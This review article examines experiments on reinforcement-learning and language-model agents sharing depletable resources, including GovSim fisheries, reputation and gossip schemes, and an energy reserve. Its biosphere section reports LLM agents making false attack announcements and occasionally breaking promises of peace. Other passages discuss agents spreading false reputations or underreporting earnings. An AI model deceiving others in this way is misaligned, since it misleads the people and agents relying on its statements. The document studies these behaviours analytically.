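With unlimited gossip, the agents aimed the beam more accurately at others with bad reputations, but they shared the apples less equally and spent slightly more time in time-out. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole group and had little chance to recover. With local gossip, the agents kept most of the gain in sustainability and shared the apples about as equally as they did without gossip.

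Most of the increase in the harvest did not require gossip, because agents that kept their opinions to themselves also harvested more than twice as much as those without reputation. Wu and Silva's baseline removed both the opinions and the reward for a good reputation, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The reward gave an agent 100 more points if its reputation was 0.1 higher throughout a 1,000-step episode, nearly as many as it earned from its whole harvest of apples.

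Changing the reach of gossip also changed that reward. Suppose one agent sees a rival misbehave at every step and no other agent ever does. Without gossip, the witness's opinion falls to −1 while the other eight stay at 0, so the rival's reputation falls no lower than −1/9. With unlimited gossip, everyone adopts the average opinion after each step and the witness then lowers it again, so the rival's reputation eventually approaches −1, a penalty nine times as large. Wider gossip may therefore have improved sustainability partly by punishing agents more heavily for the same conduct. To test the effect of reach alone, a researcher would have to adjust the weight on reputation so that a typical offence reduced the reward by the same amount in every version.

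Wu and Silva also tested gossip in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which 15 agents met in random groups of five. Agents with reputation cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds, while those without it defected. The reach of gossip made little difference to cooperation. Wu and Silva suggest that agents in this game quickly gained first-hand experience of most of the others and so had less to learn from gossip.

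### Fairness among unequal harvesters

Comparing earnings works badly when some agents earn more for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, trained ten agents in the apple game, five of which received 1.5 points per apple and five only 0.5. Suppose all ten pick apples at the same rate, and recent earnings are 3 for each high earner and 1 for each low earner. Under the envy formula with a weight of 5, each low earner loses about 5.6 points per step, far more than the 0.5 it gains from an apple, even though no agent has behaved greedily.

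When Demir and colleagues used the envy and guilt penalties in this game, the low earners stopped moving and left the high earners to collect the apples. The researchers also tried a related method meant to encourage fairness, which penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average earnings to its own moves away from a target. With that method, the two types fired the time-out beam equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. The low earners had apparently learned to aim at the high earners, which had done nothing wrong, because removing one narrowed the gap in earnings.

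Demir and colleagues made three changes to both methods:

- They compared each agent's recent earnings with its own lowest and highest so far. If the high earner at 3 has ranged from 0 to 6, and the low earner at 1 has ranged from 0 to 2, both score 0.5 and neither has anything to envy.
- They gave each agent its own weight on fairness, so that a designer can hold agents with more influence on the environment to a higher standard.
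- They replaced the full list of everyone's earnings with local estimates. An agent reads the scores of the agents it can see, and for those out of sight it takes the most recent estimate held by any visible agent.

With these changes, both types of agent harvested actively, the gap in time-outs disappeared and the harvest became more sustainable. When all agents earned the same per apple but five had a wider beam, the original penalties increased the gap between the two types, and the revised penalties removed it.

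Demir and colleagues conclude that local information works as well as full information. Their main comparison tests all three changes at once against the original methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of local information. Testing a group that had the new scores and weights but could see everyone's earnings would show how much, if anything, the agents lose by relying on local estimates.

The new score can also penalize the wrong agent. Suppose a greedy agent's recent earnings peaked at 10 and fell to 5 after it stripped its patch, while a careful agent's have climbed to 4 and stayed there. The greedy agent scores 0.5 and the careful one 1, so the careful agent is penalized for being ahead. Even after correcting for unequal rewards, an agent can't tell who over-harvested unless it knows what the others took and how much was left when they took it.

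### False reports and the cost of monitoring

Wu and Silva assumed that all agents pass on their opinions truthfully, but noted that agents might spread false judgements about competitors or hide bad news about themselves. This is a serious risk with unlimited gossip, because one agent that keeps reporting −1 about a rival could drive the rival's reputation towards −1 if nobody else was watching. Without gossip, the same liar could lower it by no more than 1/9. The lie would also let others shoot the rival without harming their own reputations.

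An honest witness who gave the rival good marks just as often would pull the average back towards zero. Averaging therefore gives some protection if enough agents see the same events. The method of Demir and colleagues lacks this protection because each agent keeps only the newest estimate. A liar could replace every older, honest report by putting the current time on a false figure. Agents would also have a reason to underreport their own earnings, since an agent that appeared poor would attract less envy.

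Checking reports takes more measurement. A water meter can record how much a valve drew, but judging whether that was excessive also requires the water level at the time. The apple studies needed more detail, such as how many apples surrounded each one picked. Every agent also holds an opinion of every other, so ten agents hold 90 opinions and a hundred hold 9,900. Local gossip reduces the number of messages at each step, but each agent still has to store its opinions of all the others.

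People do not always use such records well either. In the experiment with linked forests, groups that could chat earned less when they also saw one another's hours and harvests.

### When agents have no motive to care

There is little evidence that seeing who harvested what leads agents to show restraint unless they have a built-in motive. The water plant experiment came close to testing this directly. When water was very scarce, selfish controllers that could see their neighbours' draws used it up as fast as those that could not. However, controllers could punish a neighbour only by drawing more water, which hurt everyone.

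A fine or a time-out can single out an offender, but selfish agents have little reason to use it for the group's benefit. If punishing lowers the punisher's reward by *p*, and the better behaviour that follows raises the group's total reward by *B*, shared equally among *N* agents, the punisher gains only when *B/N* is greater than *p*. Punishment is then a public good, and each agent would rather leave it to someone else. The time-out beam also benefits the shooter directly, because removing any rival leaves more apples for the shooter. But that gives the shooter a reason to hit whoever is easiest to remove, whether or not that agent over-harvested.

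Reputation has a similar weakness. A selfish agent benefits from a good name only if others treat it better, which they have to learn to do. Wu and Silva's agents did not need to discover this benefit, because they received a reward directly for their reputation. According to the 2025 Clean Up paper, such built-in motives are mathematically equivalent to adding an ordinary term to the reward. The reputation bonus therefore amounts to a subsidy for good conduct and a tax on bad conduct. The designer of a water system who can measure conduct accurately enough to set these rewards could charge for over-harvesting directly, without relying on gossip among the agents.

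An experiment with four groups would separate the effect of seeing reputations from the effect of being rewarded for them. One group would have both visible reputations and the reward, one only the visible reputations, one only the reward, and one neither. If agents that could see reputations but earned nothing from them still limited their harvests, traceability alone would have changed their incentives. If the reward worked just as well with reputations hidden, the designer would not need to show them.

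The motive can restrain a group even when only some of its agents have it, which matters when a designer controls only some of the users of a resource. In the apple game, one envious agent restrained four others, and four imitators restrained a selfish one. Giving guilt to only some agents does not restrain the rest, because the guilty agents hold back and leave more for the selfish ones to take.

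## Testing whether language-model agents over-harvest

A language-model agent usually has no experience with the resource before the test begins. A program prompts a large language model with the rules, the state of the stock and a record of past events, and the model replies with the amount to harvest. The model isn't then trained on its rewards, so failed training on this resource can't explain a collapse. Possible causes are the goal or wording in the prompt, or a bad forecast, since an agent may try to preserve the fish stock but miscalculate how many fish it can take.

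Most groups of recent models keep a plentiful resource going. The usual test is GovSim, a simulated fishery with five agents, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The best model then kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs, and most models never did. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery. Groups that could talk but not pass binding rules reached the last round, with at least one agent still fishing, in 29 of 40 runs. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game with four equal agents. GPT-5, o3 and three models from 2024 lasted all twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in two runs out of five.

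Part of the improvement comes from differences between the tests. GPT-4o-mini, one of Borah's three models from 2024, empties the lake in the first month of GovSim itself. Borah limits each agent to a quarter of a full pool per round and rewards agents for what they leave behind, while Rehm's agents need a minimum catch to stay in the game.

### The rules of GovSim

The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, all five agents privately choose a catch, and the simulation carries out the choices simultaneously. It then reveals every agent's catch, and the agents discuss whatever they like. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses permanently. A run lasts at most twelve months. Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same arithmetic, and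 worded the instructions to avoid suggesting either greed or cooperation.

If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and double to 100, so the group can go on indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month:

| Month | Stock before the catch | Total catch | Stock left | Stock after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

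Each agent ends up with 32 tonnes instead of 120. Any shortfall doubles every month until the group cuts its catch, so even if only one agent takes 11 tonnes a month while the other four take 10, the lake will be empty in month six.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Every agent in a group used the same model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent |
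|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

Models did better with fish than with sheep or factories. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated only the fishery, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going in every run, as did DeepSeek-V3, which the original study had not included. The smaller models emptied the lake within two months, as before.

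In the reproduction, GPT-4-turbo agents caught the full 120 tonnes each. GPT-4o agents survived just as long but caught only 71 tonnes each, because they took much less than the lake could replace.

### Greed or bad forecasting

The groups that failed at once mostly ended with 20 tonnes per agent, a fifth of the lake. In the reproduction, GPT-4o-mini agents took exactly 20 tonnes each in the first month of every run, which divided the stock equally but left nothing to breed. This looks more like a mistake about regrowth than an attempt to get ahead of the others. One GPT-4o-mini agent, in a group with DeepSeek agents, later explained its catch as an attempt to get ahead, but a model's after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

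Piatti and colleagues also thought that forecasting was the main problem. They gave each model four sets of 150 short problems about the resource. Models that did better on the problems also survived longer, and survival correlated most strongly with the test in which a model chose a sustainable catch without a group discussion. Even the best models chose correctly at most 30 percent of the time. The correlation doesn't show which skill mattered, because stronger models tend to do better on all four sets.

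In a more direct test, Piatti and colleagues changed the prompt by adding a line to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They based the line on universalization, which means judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it. Across the models they tried, the line lengthened survival by four months on average and raised each agent's total by 29 units.

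The line makes a moral point, but it also supplies the answer to the arithmetic. The reproduction's results suggest that the arithmetic mattered. With the added line, GPT-4o-mini agents lasted twelve months instead of one and caught exactly 120 tonnes each. GPT-4o agents, who had been taking too little, raised their total from 71 tonnes to 116, which an appeal to restraint would not explain.

The number may also have helped the agents coordinate, since all five saw it and could expect the others to use it. Two more runs would help separate these explanations. In one, each agent would get the sustainable amount with no mention of what everyone does. In the other, only one agent would get the line, so it could calculate correctly but couldn't expect the others to do the same.

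Wording can change agents' behaviour even when they get no such number. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where the agents have to remove rubbish as it builds up. They describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but nearly all the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for twelve months. In some runs the agents discussed a rota, which they never did when fishing. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two reasoning instructions under the same fishery rules, and therefore the same incentives. The total catch was 207 when each agent predicted what the others would do, and 400 when each worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own role.

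### Talking after the harvest

Agents in GovSim can talk only after the first harvest, so a group that takes everything in month one never gets to agree on a limit. Piatti and colleagues therefore removed the discussion only for the four models that survived in more than 10 percent of runs. They report the resulting increase in over-use as 21 percent in one place and 22 percent in another. With discussion, these models over-used the resource in about 24 percent of their actions on average. Removing it nearly doubled that share if the reported increase is in percentage points, but raised it only to about 29 percent if the increase is relative.

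In Piatti and colleagues' written formula, an agent over-uses the lake when its own catch exceeds what the whole group could sustainably take, which is 50 tonnes from a full lake. Five agents could therefore empty the lake by catching 20 tonnes each, and none would count as over-using it. In the reproduction, agents that did this scored 100 percent for over-use, so the program evidently compares each catch with one agent's share. Borah's formula explicitly divides the sustainable catch by the number of agents.

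In the discussions, 54 percent of what the agents said was negotiation, 45 percent was information, and 1 percent was excuses and punishment combined. GPT-4-turbo classified the remarks. When it sorted a sample into finer categories, it agreed with a human reader on 72 percent of them. Later work, including *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), uses GovSim to vary the links and relationships between agents.

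A group can also agree on a fixed catch when its limit needs to fall with the stock. Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents, and the lake lasted 3.7 months on average. If one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month and the rest take 10, the stock recovers only to 80 tonnes. If everyone then takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake runs out in month four. The group would have to cut to 8 tonnes each to keep the stock at 80. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents joined by one GPT-4o-mini agent cut their catches when necessary and survived all twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one run in three survived.

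### Whether GovSim is a dilemma

Piatti and colleagues call GovSim a social dilemma, but they did not draw a Schelling diagram. For two simple policies, the rules are enough to work out the payoffs. Suppose that one policy takes 10 tonnes every month, while the other asks for the whole lake in the first month. Suppose also that when agents ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Over twelve months, one agent catches:

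| Other agents that take 10 a month | Taking 10 a month | Asking for everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 31 |
| 3 | 7 | 43 |
| 4 | 120 | 71 |

This game meets the three formal conditions, but an agent gains nothing by over-harvesting the lake when the other four hold back. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, as in the second four-boat fishery.

A smaller, temporary excess doesn't help either. If the others keep taking 10 tonnes each, an agent that takes one extra tonne this month has to take two fewer next month to bring the lake back to 100. It would gain only if it valued a tonne next month less than half as much as a tonne this month.

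A known final month changes this. An agent that takes 10 tonnes a month for eleven months and then asks for everything ends with about 181 tonnes. If all five agents plan to do that, a tonne left in month eleven becomes two tonnes in month twelve, and each agent gets 0.4 tonnes of it. An agent therefore does better by taking the tonne in month eleven. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. A researcher who wants to test restraint over a long period should therefore hide the end date or choose it at random.

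Piatti and colleagues came closest to testing a defector when they added a greedy newcomer to an existing group. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The newcomer had no record of what the group had done before. Survival fell from eight runs in fifteen to five, which could easily be chance. The average total fell more clearly, from 66 units to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first and reduced it after the others objected.

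Equality fell from 94 to 72 on a scale where 100 means equal totals. Some of that drop is automatic, since an agent that arrives late has less time to fish. The averages also don't show whether the newcomer earned more than a cooperative agent would have in its place, which is the comparison the conditions require.

The mixed groups in the reproduction give a rough answer for one pair of models. When a GPT-4o-mini agent replaced one of five DeepSeek agents, the agents' average total catch was 96 tonnes and equality was 98, so no agent can have averaged much more than 106 tonnes. In a group of five DeepSeek agents, each caught 119 tonnes. The replacement's large first catch therefore left it worse off, as the calculation predicts, though it might have done better by refusing to cut back later.

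Borah's game has a stronger temptation. Four agents share a pool of up to $120, whose remainder doubles after each round. An agent that takes an amount *z* is paid

$$\frac{z}{3} + \frac{\text{amount left in the pool}}{4}.$$

An agent that takes $15 gains 5 points but loses 3.75 because less remains in the pool. Its net gain is 1.25 points whatever the others do, while the group loses 10. If all four agents take $15, the pool still recovers fully every round, so they can keep doing this forever, all earning less than they could. When the two policies are taking nothing and taking $15, the game meets all three conditions, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to take $15.

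Survival is therefore a poor sign of cooperation here. Four agents that take nothing would earn 1,440 points over twelve rounds, while four that always defect by taking $15 would earn 960. GPT-5 and o3 groups survived every run but earned only about 925 points, close to the result for constant defection. Borah's efficiency score still gave both a perfect 1.0 because it measures how much agents extract. GovSim's score does the same, but in GovSim the catch is the whole payoff. GPT-4o groups extracted less and scored 0.81, but earned more points (1,052).

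The high survival rates also depended on the agents having equal power. GPT-5 groups survived every run even when one agent moved last under the usual limit, but they never survived when that agent could take everything that remained.

### An energy reserve with a planner's benchmark

Another way to judge a group is to compute what self-interested agents would do in the same system. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) does this for four electricity users who share a reserve. Each user produces surplus energy by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours at night. After using their own surplus, the four still need a total of 11 kilowatt-hours a night.

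The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full, the level at which it regrows fastest. Researchers can change the regrowth rate. An agent can store energy in its own battery, contribute to the reserve, switch off some of its demand or draw from the reserve. The public grid covers any remaining shortfall. Researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply running and warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity for everyone. The agents could not talk or see one another's actions, and they did not know how long the run would last.

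Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured the reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of its most productive level over 24 rounds. Each figure is an average of ten runs:

| Most the reserve can regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
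| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when regrowth could cover their needs, but none did when regrowth fell short. At the lowest rate, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied the reserve. To prevent this, the agents needed to save or contribute only 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, under 5 percent of their total demand. If they had neither saved nor contributed anything, the reserve would have run out in round ten under the regrowth rule. The three models took 14 to 20 rounds on average to empty it, which suggests they held back somewhat.

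Whether the agents faced a dilemma depends on their patience. The researchers' scoring treats switching off one kilowatt-hour of use as half as great a loss as buying one from the grid, so call these losses 0.5 and 1. If a saved kilowatt-hour later replaces one from the grid, the group saves 1, but the agent that saved it gets back only 0.25, so drawing the energy now is better for the agent but worse for the group. When the reserve is below half full, however, saved energy also increases regrowth. Once one kilowatt-hour has grown into more than two, saving also benefits the individual agent, if it is willing to wait.

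The computed benchmarks fit this reasoning. The researchers first found the best common policy for the group, which kept the reserve healthy at every regrowth rate. They then searched for an equilibrium of an empirical game in which each user maximised only its own result. With a discount factor of 0.95, these self-interested users also left no reserve gap. With a factor of 0.90, they left gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two lower regrowth rates, close to those of the Grok groups.

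The experiment therefore shows that depletion was avoidable, and that self-interest alone need not cause it. An impatient user's interests do conflict with the group's. But the prompt contained no discount factor, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. More reasoning effort reduced the Gemini groups' gap from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that this model had planned poorly. It made no significant difference to the other two models.

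The benchmark is also limited to policies that contribute, save and draw fixed fractions, and it counts an equilibrium as stable if the best deviation found gains no more than about 5 percent. A zero gap means only that the reserve stayed healthy, so selfish users might still divide the costs worse than the planner would.

### Letting the agents make binding rules

Besides talking about limits, Rehm's agents could propose laws after each harvest. These laws were short computer programs that might cap catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. A checker tried out each proposal and showed the voters its effects. Laws that won a majority took effect automatically and stayed in force.

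Each of the five agents needed 7 tonnes per round. One that caught less used its savings, and had to leave permanently if these ran out. Rehm counted a run as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody left through poverty, even if the group had expelled someone. Eight models played five runs each under every condition:

| Fishery | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty: the lake can supply 50 tonnes a round | 52.5% | 75.0% |
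| Strain: supply falls to 32.5, just enough on average over the run | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity: supply falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain in the plentiful fishery is promising but uncertain. Its *p*-value was 0.035 before Rehm corrected for six comparisons and 0.211 after. Failures in that fishery do involve over-harvesting, because the agents needed 35 tonnes a round and could have taken 50 without reducing the stock of a full lake.

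Under fatal scarcity, the lake supplies enough for exactly four agents, so all five can stay only if they have savings to cover the difference. The group can lose a member even if no one over-harvests, so a starving agent is not evidence of a social dilemma over harvesting. The agents instead have a conflict over who should leave. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for laws they had drafted 85 percent of the time when the law would expel another agent, but 3 percent of the time when the checker showed that it would expel its author.

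Groups in all three conditions often proposed expelling a member, but they passed only 1.6 percent of the proposals in which the checker identified the victim, compared with 35 percent of proposals to cap catches. Rehm then asked models to vote on different versions of one expulsion law. Support was 8 percent when the preview named the victim and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program.

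The groups' refusal to expel anyone explained only some of their failures. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law took effect, but the success rate rose only to 15 percent. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5 percent, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. A common fund of 100 tonnes also raised it to 27.5 percent, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Most groups with the fund still failed, although it could cover a shortfall of 7 tonnes a round for 14 rounds, which was enough to feed everyone if they kept the lake productive and passed a law to share the fund.

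### Queues and budgets that do not regrow

Agents can also overload a resource that has no stock to deplete. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

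Anthropic attributes this to the tendency of copies of one model to choose the same action in the same situation. A choice that would be harmless for one agent can overwhelm the system when all of them make it. The same tendency can lead a group to divide all the fish in a lake equally in the first month.

The incentives resemble those of a social dilemma, since an agent that asks more often may get ahead of the rest while slowing the queue for everyone. Anthropic reports severe congestion, but not how many jobs a restrained group would have completed or whether one restrained agent would have lost its place, so the formal conditions for a dilemma remain untested. An experimenter could test them by limiting the request rate of some agents and comparing how many jobs the limited and unlimited agents completed. In a separate experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the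 payoffs create the conflict by design. The agents could communicate, but all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

Groups can also do badly without taking too much. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents working for 4 to 16 researchers a shared overnight budget of computing tokens, too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, while a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64 percent. Larger teams did worse, partly because many agents never acted. Among Claude Sonnet 5 teams, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. The budget did not regrow, so restraint could not have increased it. The agents mainly needed someone to decide which jobs should come first.

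## Changing what language-model agents can see and say

A researcher can change what a language-model agent knows by editing its prompt, without retraining it. This makes experiments on information quick to run, but one line in a prompt can both inform an agent and steer it. In GovSim, the line about what would happen if everyone over-harvested also included the sustainable catch. Later experiments often combine information and steering too, so a reader has to check what each one changed.

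### Seeing what neighbours own

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 GPT-5-mini agents compete over industry while sharing one stock, the biosphere. Each agent has about five neighbours on a random network. It starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of weapons. Each turn it can build or convert blocks and attack one neighbour. If agent *i* holds $k_i$ polluting blocks, $g_i$ clean blocks and $r_i$ weapons, the biosphere shrinks each turn by

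$$\sum_i \big[k_i+\max(r_i-g_i,\,0)\big].$$

If it reaches zero, all the agents lose. Otherwise the game runs for 40 turns or until only one agent remains.

The biosphere never regrows, so agents can preserve it only by running clean industry and keeping few weapons. The researchers told the agents that clean industry could restore it, to see how agents act on a false description of their environment.

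An attacker wins if it has more weapons than its target. Both sides then lose as many weapons as the target had, and the attacker can seize one industrial block for each weapon it has left. An agent without any industry is out of the game.

In the first 96 runs, half the groups could see their neighbours' blocks and half could not. Attacks nearly tripled when agents could see the blocks, presumably because they could pick out weak targets. Yet these groups kept 22.6 percent of the biosphere on average, compared with 3.5 percent for the others. About twice as many of their runs ended in coexistence, with several agents still in the game. On average, 55 percent of agents survived in both conditions.

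These results are compatible if survivors include agents that nobody had eliminated by the time the biosphere ran out. The survival figure of 0.55 without the view must include such agents, because 39 of the 48 runs ended with the biosphere exhausted. If everyone in those 39 runs counted as dead, average survival could be no higher than 9/48, or 0.19. Agents that could not see their neighbours rarely fought, so many were still alive when the biosphere ran out and they all lost. Agents that could see their neighbours eliminated one another more often, but the remaining ones were more likely to reach the last turn.

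The fighting may even have helped preserve the biosphere. Suppose an agent with 12 weapons and 5 clean blocks attacks one with 8 weapons and 10 clean blocks. Before the battle, the attacker's surplus weapons drain 7 units per turn. Afterwards it has 4 weapons, which drain nothing, and any polluting industry it seizes pollutes as much as before. Bhandary and colleagues did not test this explanation, but something similar happened in the apple game, where the time-out beam protected the apples even though no agent learned restraint from it.

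Each combination of settings ran only once, with starting stocks from 1,000 to 10,000 units. If nobody changed them, the agents' initial blocks would drain 100 units per turn, so the smallest stock would last 10 turns and the largest would outlast the game. The averages therefore combine games the agents could survive without changing anything with games they could not.

### Announcing one thing and doing another

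In a second batch of runs, every agent could see its neighbours' blocks, and the stock started at 6,000 units or more. Some groups could also announce whether they would attack next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues found that agents exhausted the biosphere in 40 percent of runs without announcements and 7 percent of runs with them. However, the share of agents that survived was also lower with announcements, at 0.35 compared with 0.65, and attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. Someone responsible for the biosphere would therefore welcome announcements, but a user who wants their own agent to survive might not.

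The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what each agent did on the following turn. They found that 44 percent were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65 percent when it allowed lying. In most of these cases, the agent did not carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbour from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 percent of cases.

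The 44 percent may include honest changes of mind as well as deception, because an agent gets new information between its announcement and its next move, including its neighbours' announcements. The rise of 21 percentage points with permission to lie is better evidence that some agents intended to mislead, since honest changes of plan should occur in both conditions. A researcher could separate deception from honest changes directly by asking each agent for its private plan when it makes its announcement.

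Some groups also saw a record of how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions. The record left the overall rate of false announcements about the same, but agents broke promises of peace less often. No runs with the record exhausted the biosphere, compared with 13 percent of runs without it, and the share of the biosphere left at the end was about 15 percentage points higher. Agents may have learned whose threats to ignore, but the experiment does not show this. The announcements concerned only attacks, so they cannot be used to estimate how often agents would lie about their harvests.

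### Seeing how much is left

None of these agents knew the size of the biosphere. In a further experiment, the researchers reported it at every turn to some groups, with five runs per condition. In their detailed results for a stock of 10,000, groups that knew the level kept 57 percent of the stock, compared with 73 percent for groups that didn't. This is the opposite of the effect they describe in their abstract, where they say that reporting the level reduced depletion.

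That is about 108 units of use per turn instead of 68. Agents that could see a large reserve may have used more of what they could spare. This is not necessarily over-harvesting, because every one of these runs ended in coexistence and leftover biosphere is worth nothing after the last turn.

With a stock of 2,000, every group exhausted the biosphere whether or not it saw the level, though the groups that saw it fought less. Under the rules, the stock would have lasted if each agent had converted three of its five polluting blocks at the start, then built no more, and kept its weapons below its clean industry. The group would then have used 40 units per turn. Seeing the level didn't lead the agents to do this, perhaps because they still believed that clean industry could restore the stock.

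### Telling agents how they stand with one another

The networks in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* show which pairs of GovSim agents had a stated relationship, and whether it was good or bad. The study varied only these relationships, and all agents could talk to one another throughout. A prompt might give John's attitude towards Kate as 1, the friendliest value, and his attitude towards Jack as −1, the most hostile. Other versions described how far agents trusted one another's statements or followed one another's proposals. Every agent saw all the stated relationships.

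In groups of three, every pair had a relationship. Groups of five had four relationships, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. Each group used one of four models, and each condition ran five times. The researchers scored each condition out of 100. Survival and avoiding over-use made up three quarters of the weight, and total catch and equality made up the rest.

We can find the effect of the relationships by comparing good and bad ones on the same network. In groups of three, good relationships gave a clearly higher score in 10 of 12 comparisons. GPT-4.1 scored 81 or 82 points higher with good relationships than with bad ones, for all three kinds of relationship. By the published weights, that gain is about the difference between emptying the lake in the first month and sustaining a full catch for twelve months, so nearly every run must have changed.

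Most of that gap came from the harm done by hostility. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 did about as well with no stated relationships as with good ones. Good relationships sometimes helped other models and sometimes hurt them. Even stating that all relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons among groups of three. A careful test therefore needs two controls, one that states neutral relationships and one that doesn't mention relationships.

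The effect of the network appears when all relationships are good and only their arrangement changes. When Llama 3.3 70B was told that the agents followed one another's proposals, it gained 41 points over its baseline with a chain, 27 with a star and 0.3 with a tree. But with five runs per condition, a single run that survives instead of collapsing at once moves the average by about 16 points, which is more than the difference between the chain and the star. The fully connected network can't be compared directly with these three because its groups had three agents instead of five.

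To learn how communication links affect agents, a researcher would have to restrict who can message whom, both with and without stated relationships. If each agent can message only the next one in a chain, a proposed catch limit takes several exchanges to reach everyone, and GovSim agents may catch all the fish in the lake before then.

Friendlier agents may also agree on the wrong thing. In the same study, three agents debated exam questions. They resolved 77 percent of their initial disagreements when the prompt said that they followed one another's recommendations, compared with 34 percent when it said that they opposed them. However, the share of those agreements that were correct was 58 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. In a fishery, a group that readily agrees on a catch still needs to check that the fish can regrow enough to replace it.

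### Coordinating without discussion

Yuan and colleagues, who ran GovSim without discussion, also tested reasoning instructions beyond the two already described. The five agents, labelled A0 to A4, all ran on Qwen3.5-35B. Each instruction was tested in 150 games, 50 each with fish, sheep and factories.

| Instruction to each agent | Share of the 12 months survived | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|
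| Take the most useful action | 26.5% | 155 |
| Predict the others and respond | 32.2% | 207 |
| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 59.2% | 342 |
| Work out a division of labour | 85.2% | 400 |
| Work out a division of labour, with the others' past catches hidden | 81.5% | 407 |

The survival figures appear to be shares of the twelve months, not shares of games. One method scored 8.3 percent, or one month in twelve, and caught exactly 100 units, the whole resource. A group that kept the resource full could take 600 units in a year, so even the best method left a third of the possible catch untaken.

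The successful instruction, which Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene, has each agent decide whether the agents' roles already divide up the work, and whether they need to act on something together, divide it or take turns. For a resource that agents use up, the instruction advises splitting it into separate shares. If every agent works out the same split, no agent has to propose it.

That advice partly substitutes for a discussion. In the last two rows, hiding the agents' past catches from one another made no significant difference, which suggests that they gained little from seeing them. They still saw the resource itself, so they could work out a share for the coming month.

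When agents were told to predict what the others would do, adding the same two questions raised survival only from 32.2 to 39.1 percent. According to Yuan and colleagues, an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. They did not run the same model with the usual discussion, so we don't know whether their method works as well as discussion.

Agents sometimes do need labels that distinguish them. In another game, two agents had to choose different targets at the same moment. Agents using Theory of Scene completed 0.7 percent of episodes when they had identical descriptions and no randomness in their replies, and 92.7 percent when they were also given the labels A0 and A1. In the fishery, five identical agents can each take 10 tonnes without labels, but they would need them to fish on different days.

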